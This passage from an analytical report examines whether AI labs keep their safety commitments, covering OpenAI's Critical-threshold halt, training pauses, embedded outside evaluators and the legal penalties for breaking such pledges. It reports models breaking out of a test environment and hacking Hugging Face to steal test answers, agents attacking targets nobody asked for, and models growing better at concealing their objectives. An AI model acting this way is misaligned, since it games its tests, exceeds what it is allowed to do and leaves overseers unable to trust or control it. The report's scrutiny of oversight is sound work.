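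Choi and colleagues' model supports part of this, because in it an admission of failure is the only announcement that customers can fully believe. Anthropic's admission that it wouldn't commit to pausing alone is more informative than a promise that well-informed readers already doubted. But readers who had believed the promise lost a real assurance. Anthropic also had options beyond those that Williams and Freund compared. They suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. Such promises cost far less than a pause, so the company would have had less reason to break them later.

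### Exceptions for what rivals do

Other labs have dealt with the same problem by keeping their promises and adding an exception. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

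OpenAI can use its exception only if a rival has released a dangerous system. That is narrower than the exception Anthropic had from 2024 to 2026, which it could use if a rival was on track to pass a threshold. Google DeepMind's 2025 caveat is broader than either, since it said the company might not adopt its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones.

Such an exception makes a promise easier to keep, because it removes the case in which keeping it would hurt the lab most. It also lets the least careful lab influence other labs' standards. Suppose three labs have safeguards rated 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, and the third releases a dangerous model. If the other two have OpenAI's exception, each could lower its safeguards to 4 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition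 was met.

The requirement to publicly acknowledge an adjustment is probably the most useful of the four conditions, because people would know when the promise had changed. OpenAI didn't cite the exception when Astra reached its highest risk level, although competitors were also building models with advanced hacking abilities.

### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has two risk levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified the safeguards and security standards for the Critical level.

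OpenAI's framework says that a Critical model needs safeguards during development that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, so writing down some standards isn't enough to end the halt, even though the commitment to halt, read literally, suggests it is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Readers therefore couldn't know in advance what a halt would involve.

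The lower level had already caused a dispute. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity. Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) that critics said OpenAI had skipped the required protections against a model acting on its own harmful goals. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that this one hadn't shown that ability.

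OpenAI's text can be read both ways. It mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk but lists the safeguard separately, without that condition. The critics' reading seems more natural, but the ambiguity was in the document from the start, so this was a disagreement about wording rather than a clear breach.

A more serious dispute followed an attack in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that at least the unreleased model looked Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project agreed, but noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have included. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It later said that Astra was the first model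 it had rated Critical, and that Astra had no part in the attack. If Calvin was right, the promise's condition had been met before OpenAI acknowledged it.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Over the next three weeks it described several different stoppages, some of which involved reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

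| Work | What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Paused them right after the July incident, then restarted them case by case | The Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls | Paused it from August 7; much of it was still paused on August 18 | Astra's possible Critical rating |
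| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back until August 28 | The need for better safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Smaller training runs and evaluations | Continued under stricter controls | They helped to test the safeguards |

Major news outlets confirmed the pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Forlini also reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical, but in its own post that day, OpenAI said only that the model "may" meet the threshold.

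When the promise took effect matters for deciding whether OpenAI kept it. OpenAI gave Astra a definite Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1, four days after restarting its largest run and two days before releasing the model. If the promise took effect only then, there was almost no halt, although OpenAI could say that its safeguards were ready by that date. If it took effect on August 7, OpenAI held back its largest run for three more weeks but continued some other work on Astra.

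The earlier date is fairer because OpenAI began acting on the possible rating then, before the framework strictly required it to. Judged from that date, it partly kept its promise. It stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new controls but didn't halt all development. That is close to what the framework requires if we read its passages together. The two-week pause is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI attributed it to the hack and might have paused without any framework.

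Several things made the promise easier to keep than the one in the opening example. The delay was short, with Astra coming out 27 days after OpenAI first announced its possible rating, though OpenAI said the work came at "great cost". The hack had also put the company under intense public scrutiny. Several senior safety staff had already gone, and in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort and argued that more researchers would have left without it.

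A year-long pause would be a much harder test, and OpenAI may face it under different rules. On the day it confirmed the pause, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates from 2023. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, since OpenAI was adding safeguards earlier in training. But it would also give the company a chance to reconsider its promise to halt, now that it has experienced the consequences of halting.

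### Anthropic pauses without a promise

Anthropic paused some training too, six months after withdrawing its general promise to pause. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, the company disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents reported in July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorization while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

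According to Axios, Anthropic had argued on August 14 that the safeguards in its latest 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Given the dates, the training pause was probably already under way or about to begin. This doesn't quite contradict its later statement, because a company can choose a pause that it doesn't think it needs. But an outsider could have learned little from the August 14 statement about what Anthropic was doing.

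In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, which still had a promise to halt, and Anthropic, which had dropped its own, both stopped some training for a few weeks after their models misbehaved. Anthropic's pause supports its claim, added to the RSP in April, that it "would strongly consider pausing" even when no promise required it, and weakens the idea that labs pause only because they have promised to. With only two labs and such similar incidents, it's impossible to say how much OpenAI's promise contributed to its pause.

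The promise did give people outside the companies a standard to cite. Within days of OpenAI disclosing the hack, Calvin could point to the framework's definition of Critical and ask whether the company disputed that its model had met it. Nobody could ask Anthropic an equivalent question, because it had no rule for when the pause should start or what conditions had to be met before training resumed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses at both companies were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

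## What became of the September 2026 pledges to slow down and admit outside evaluators?

On September 12, 2026, fifteen days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, the leaders of four frontier labs publicly supported slower AI development, but none promised to slow down alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. By early December, Anthropic had delivered most of what Amodei promised about evaluators, while OpenAI had started a narrower program.

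### Four statements in nine hours

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack in the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

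Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

The essay proposed that each frontier lab admit evaluators, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the step on evaluators came with a promise: "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." The company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

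Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the cofounder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

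Altman's post went further than the other two. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the rest of it, in which Altman called admitting evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same" and said OpenAI would have "more to share soon". The natural reading is that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access as Anthropic, though a very literal reader could argue that Altman promised only to make a commitment later.

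Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but didn't say their companies would do anything. Their statements therefore don't support Berkowitz's claim that the executives had "vowed to limit themselves", and Google DeepMind won't have broken a promise made on September 12 if it never admits an outside evaluator.

Altman's promise looks like a reactive preannouncement, since it came two and a half hours after a competitor's and had no date. In Wu and colleagues' survey, products announced in response to a competitor tended to have longer delays. But Altman also wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and in July 1,386 employees of frontier labs had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Both executives were therefore also responding to their own staff.

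### An election, a stock offering and a dare

The midterm elections were less than eight weeks away. According to Berkowitz, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

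The two companies that made promises, OpenAI and Anthropic, were in different financial positions. Altman said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift toward safety to have drawbacks but thought maintaining confidence in American AI companies was worth it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and needed to reassure investors that safety problems wouldn't derail the sale. By October it was devoting a large part of its investor presentation to its safety measures, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its safety promise probably helped with investors, though they may dislike safety measures that reduce revenue.

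Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the episode was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

Daring a lab to slow down alone can produce strong evidence that it is sincere, but not that it is bluffing. A lab that did so would risk losing its position, so one that refused might sincerely believe that it would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Amodei had written that even the democracies together could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Admitting outside evaluators is a fairer test because a lab can do it without waiting for anyone else.

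### The White House accord

The White House accord followed seventeen days later. Its voluntary terms cover safety controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It had no deadlines when the six companies signed it. Google and Musk's company both signed, taking on obligations that their leaders' September 12 posts had not contained.

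However, the accord commits companies to less outside scrutiny than Amodei and Altman had promised. According to Anthropic, companies pledge to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could meet that pledge by hiring an auditor to examine a set of documents, without giving anyone a desk, a laptop or a way to ask its engineers questions.

The accord also did little to slow development. Basu listed "press ahead" among its terms. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

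A timetable for the accord appeared on December 3. It calls for an auditor, an internal team and a roadmap for controls by December 31, then internal standards and a board review by January 31, 2027. None of the five items requires a company to develop its models more slowly. Each has a date, so anyone can tell if a company is late. The items are also fairly easy. Appointing people and writing documents resembles the easier half of Anthropic's roadmap, where the company met three of four goals on time. The first deadline came only four weeks after the timetable, and we should expect most companies to meet it.

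### METR moves in at Anthropic

Thirty-three days after Amodei's promise, on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

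Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, IT之家 reports. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified.

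METR published two results on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic let METR publish this unwelcome finding even though the company was about to sell shares.

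The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely.

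For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October. The study may have come under a separate agreement, since METR did the work while the new arrangement was just beginning. Later reports will show which rule normally applies. Under the broader rule, outsiders learn what METR concluded but can't check much of its reasoning.

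Some critics don't think METR can provide that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published four days after the essay, argued that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

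The October terms only partly address the objection about independence. They rule out payment and vetoes, but they can't prevent friendships. The objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. But Amodei promised access and verification, and never said that METR could stop a release.

### OpenAI's four agreements

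OpenAI still hadn't announced an evaluator program on October 19, according to IT之家. It announced one on November 16, 65 days after Altman's promise, with agreements covering four organizations. The details in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and passages of the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

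| Organization | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI; findings mainly for OpenAI's own staff, with some published |
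| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Access to records and saved versions of the model from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of test scores | Six weeks on site; conclusions for the company and the public |

OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

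The November agreements are serious work on the right subjects. They cover models during training and internal use, where problems like the Hugging Face attack start. Apollo had argued in September that testing a finished model just before release couldn't have caught such problems because they arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions and other restrictions affected its work. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

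A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that the team skipped a required test, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records Apollo can see don't settle it, Apollo can't report the skipped test. It can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also weakens one of the best sources of evidence.

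Goodfire's role is the least like an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

### Does the pilot meet Altman's pledge?

OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's promise, and takes the omission as a sign that the company may be retreating from it. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the access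 Altman had promised.

The critics are right about the wording. OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. An evaluator with access like an employee's could follow something odd from one project into another, but METR can follow its leads at OpenAI only within one training run. Apollo's announcement refers to "scoped rules of access" and a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, which implies that the full version is still to come.

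Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the pilot, argued that meaningful testing required "employee-equivalent access". Apollo accepted less in the pilot, perhaps because a limited pilot is more useful than none, or because it hopes to negotiate better terms later.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it called this a first phase. Giving outsiders broad access to unreleased models is risky for a company that has just had serious security failures, and a pilot is a normal way to begin. Altman gave no date, so the full promise isn't late and is best described as partly delivered. If OpenAI comes to treat the accord as the only standard it has to meet, it will have quietly replaced a strong promise with a weaker one, much as it changed the wording of its 20% computing pledge.

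### Has anyone slowed down?

The summer's training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic don't count as fulfilling the pledges in Amodei's essay, because they were already under way or over when it was published.

Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model comes closest so far to answering Sacks's dare. How much the delay slows development depends on what the company does in the meantime. If it holds back only the release to customers while its researchers use the model to build the next one, capabilities may advance as fast as before.

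In late November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing frontier development more generally. He described Anthropic's voluntary actions so far as "first steps" that the company hoped "to formalize over time". He also wrote that a halt to AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

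Coordination between labs has been harder to arrange. Companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, so Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted the company would soon learn how hard it is to slow development, let alone to get every frontier lab to agree on how.

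The industry also plans to set up a standards body, though this plan is itself still a preannouncement. The body could make promises easier to check by defining terms such as "employee-like access", which each lab now defines for itself. But its members would be setting rules for themselves, and they might choose definitions they all already meet.

International coordination has progressed a little. Amodei welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. But according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump rejected calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety more broadly.

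### Promise by promise

| Statement | What it promised | Delivered by December 5, 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on access | "Ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators | Six METR staff inside Anthropic since October | Delivered so far; "ongoing" takes time to show |
| Amodei on the evaluators' role | Check commitments, report incidents, assess training | Published reviews of research acceleration and of part of a risk report | Partly delivered |
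| Altman on access | "We will do the same" | Four pilots with limits on subject, access or time | Partly delivered, with no deadline |
| Amodei and Altman on pace | None by either company alone | Six-week delay at Anthropic | A voluntary step that neither had promised |
| Musk | None | His company signed the accord | Nothing to break from September 12 |
| Hassabis | None | Google signed the accord | Nothing to break from September 12 |
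| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | OpenAI and Anthropic have outside evaluators at work or under agreement | First deadline December 31 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both delivered something within ten weeks, which is fast for announced products. But OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised in September, like a software company releasing a product without some of its announced features.

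### Pressure or first steps?

The episode fits the pattern of announcing under threat in several respects. The statements came when Congress seemed close to acting, one came within hours of a competitor's, and the most general language had the most signatories. The private draft bill that Hashim criticized also fits.

Other evidence fits less well. OpenAI signed its agreements almost two weeks after the midterms, too late for an election-season stunt to be useful. Later in November it published data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". Anthropic accepted a review that questioned whether its models had already crossed a warning threshold. Amodei's own explanation is that a lab that adopts a good practice attracts recruits, and competitors then copy the practice to avoid losing them. Altman's quick response is what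 that explanation predicts, but he would have written the same post if he wanted to deny Anthropic an advantage.

Pressure and sincerity can also coexist, so the more useful question is whether the labs will continue once the threat recedes.

An example shows why the pilots are weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose an observer initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or to be responding only to pressure. A sincere lab might have a 90% chance of starting a pilot within a few months. A lab responding only to pressure might have a 70% chance, because a pilot takes little effort. Seeing the pilot then raises the observer's probability that the lab is sincere from 50% to only 56%.

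Suppose Congress loses interest and the pilots end. A sincere lab has a 50% chance of broadening the evaluators' access anyway, while a lab that acted only under pressure has a 10% chance. If access broadens, the probability that the lab is sincere rises to 87%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 42%. The fall is smaller than the rise because security or budget concerns might also keep a sincere lab from broadening access.

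This test will come fairly soon, when Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months end. A renewal should count for more if it lets evaluators choose their own subjects and publish what employees tell them. A refusal to renew would be most worrying if it followed a critical report. At Anthropic, it would be a useful sign if METR's next assessment could include more of the evidence behind its conclusions.

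Even with good access, evaluators may not be able to determine whether a lab is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of verification was getting ahead of the science, because companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an evaluator could cleanly confirm or refute. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Evaluators can more easily check whether a lab ran the tests it said it ran or delayed a training run for as long as it claimed.

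## What does breaking a safety commitment cost a lab?

An evaluator who finds that a lab skipped a promised test will change the lab's behavior only if the finding has consequences for the lab. As of December 5, 2026, there was no publicly known fine against a frontier lab for breaking a safety commitment, though several laws now allow one. Courts rarely held technology firms liable for vaporware either.

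### Vaporware in court

In February 1995 Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve an antitrust settlement between Microsoft and the US Department of Justice, partly because it did nothing about vaporware. Sporkin had seen internal documents suggesting that Microsoft announced a version of its QuickBasic programming language early to hold off a competing product from Borland. He called the practice "deceitful on its face". Four months later an appeals court reversed his decision and sent the case to another judge. It ruled that Sporkin couldn't reject a settlement over conduct the government hadn't charged, so it never decided whether vaporware was illegal.

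The cases against IBM took longer and were no more conclusive. Control Data, which made very fast computers, sued in 1968, claiming that IBM had announced machines it wasn't ready to build to stop customers from ordering Control Data's. IBM settled in 1973 and sold Control Data a data-processing subsidiary as part of the deal. The Justice Department filed its own suit in 1969, which included the accusation about the System/360. It dropped the suit in 1982, after IBM had stopped selling the System/360.

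Investors came closer to winning against Apple. In a 1982 press release, Apple praised the new disk drive in its forthcoming Lisa computer and said the drive had undergone extensive testing, but internal tests had found it slow and unreliable. In 1991 a jury found two Apple executives liable for about $100 million but cleared the company, and the judge threw out the verdict a few months later.

An appeals court had already rejected most of the investors' complaints about Apple's optimism over the Lisa. The claims about the disk drive survived because they concerned the present. A forecast of strong sales can turn out wrong without anyone having lied, but Apple could have checked its own test results on the day it issued the press release.

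Fisher and colleagues' defense of IBM also treated only deliberate falsehoods as harmful. That standard has some merit, because punishing honest mistakes would discourage announcements that customers and partners find useful. But it fits safety promises badly, because if a lab never builds a safeguard, the public faces the same danger whether or not the lab meant to build it.

### The penalties that labs now face

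California law goes further than punishing deliberate lies. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a short reason, within 30 days, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation, so a promise in the framework is enforceable even if the lab made it sincerely.

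SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators added this exemption while revising the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

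New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. If a large developer makes a false statement or fails to file a required report, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million, so both states cut their maximum fines by 90% before any lab had to comply.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter commits them to write a safety framework, follow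 it, and report to the EU's AI Office on each covered model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Consumer-protection law is older and covers almost any business. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, without proving intent. A first case often ends in an order instead of a fine, but breaking the order can be very expensive. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, without paying anything. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

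A lab's promise about how it handles customers' data would fit this law well. A promise to protect model weights from foreign spies fits less well, because few customers choose a chatbot for that reason. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an FTC inquiry when it filed to sell shares, but an inquiry alone doesn't show that the agency doubts the company's safety promises.

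| Law | What can bring a penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Failing to publish or follow a framework; misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | False statements; missing reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Breaching the duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
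| FTC Act (United States) | Deceptive claims to customers | Often only an order at first, with heavy fines for breaking it |

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without protections that the group thought OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI stood by its narrower reading of the framework. No penalty had been made public by December 5. The attorney general may have found the accusation wrong, too uncertain to pursue or not worth the effort, but the public can't tell which.

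### Comparing a fine with a delay

A self-interested lab keeps a promise when the cost of delivering, C, is at most q × L, where q is the chance of detection and L is the loss that would follow. A state fine adds little to L for a company with Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that rate, California's maximum fine for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue.

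Customers would keep using a lab's existing models during a delay, so the lab would lose only part of its revenue. If a delay reduced revenue by 1%, waiting 30 days would cost about $55 million. If there is a 30% chance that the state detects and punishes a breach, a $1 million fine adds $300,000 to the expected cost of breaking the promise. The state would have to prove more than 180 separate violations before the fines alone made waiting worthwhile.

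The maximum European fine changes this calculation. It is 3% of annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of about $67 billion a year. A lab that saw even a 3% chance of paying that much would rather wait 30 days. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though, and if they charged a tenth of it, the lab would wait only if it saw at least a 27% chance of paying. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so the fine gives labs no reason to keep promises that go beyond what the Act requires.

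L includes more than fines, because a lab may also lose customers, staff and investors' confidence, much as firms lost about 5% of their market value when they announced a product delay. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists lost goodwill among the risks of violating SB 53. An official finding could increase these other losses by settling whether the lab broke its promise. In the earlier example, the lab has $500 million at stake and an even chance that others would accept an outsider's account of the breach. A court ruling that everyone accepted would double its expected loss from $150 million to $300 million, and the fine itself would add little.

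### What Anthropic told investors

Since 1995, a safe harbor in US securities law has protected public companies' forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. Investors generally can't win damages over such a statement if the company labeled it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. A public company that misses a date for a safety project could usually rely on this protection.

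Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), a company's first sale of shares to the public. People who buy those shares can also sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, the document the company files before the sale, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $50, and the price falls to $40 when investors learn that the filing misdescribed the company's safety tests. Buyers could claim up to $10 a share, or $1 billion in total.

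Even so, a company isn't liable for every prediction that fails. Courts still consider specific warnings, and a sincere opinion that safeguards are adequate isn't false merely because it proves wrong. But such an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it.

Anthropic therefore had unusually strong legal reasons to be accurate when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26. The filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The filing is much less definite about what Anthropic will do with a particular model. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that a team analyzes each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company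 then decides case by case. Anthropic says it "may" delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use, so it wouldn't break its word by going ahead with a release.

Anthropic did stand by the promise about evaluators that Amodei had made in September. Mowshowitz reads the company as telling investors that it will admit embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does. That matches Amodei's essay, so the company seems to have told investors and the public the same thing, at least on this point.

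Anthropic was more forthcoming about what could go wrong. It says capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also says that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

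Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The warnings are extreme for a prospectus but milder than Amodei's estimate, which Nolan cites, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

These warnings are weaker evidence of honesty than the admissions in Choi and colleagues' model, because those admissions reduce the firm's sales. A warning in a prospectus protects the company from lawsuits, so a careless lab has as much reason to include one as a careful lab does.

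Shareholders have less power to make Anthropic act on its commitments than to make it describe them accurately. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, but an outside investor or group can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if it has held at least 10% of a specified class of voting shares for a year and keeps that stake throughout the case. Few investors could afford that in a company of Anthropic's size. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

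The IPO exclusion also covers only statements connected with the offering. Once Anthropic is a public company, it can use the safe harbor for a new roadmap goal if it adds suitable warnings. Investors would have a strong claim mainly if the company misstated a past fact, such as whether it had run a test.

### How breaches come to light

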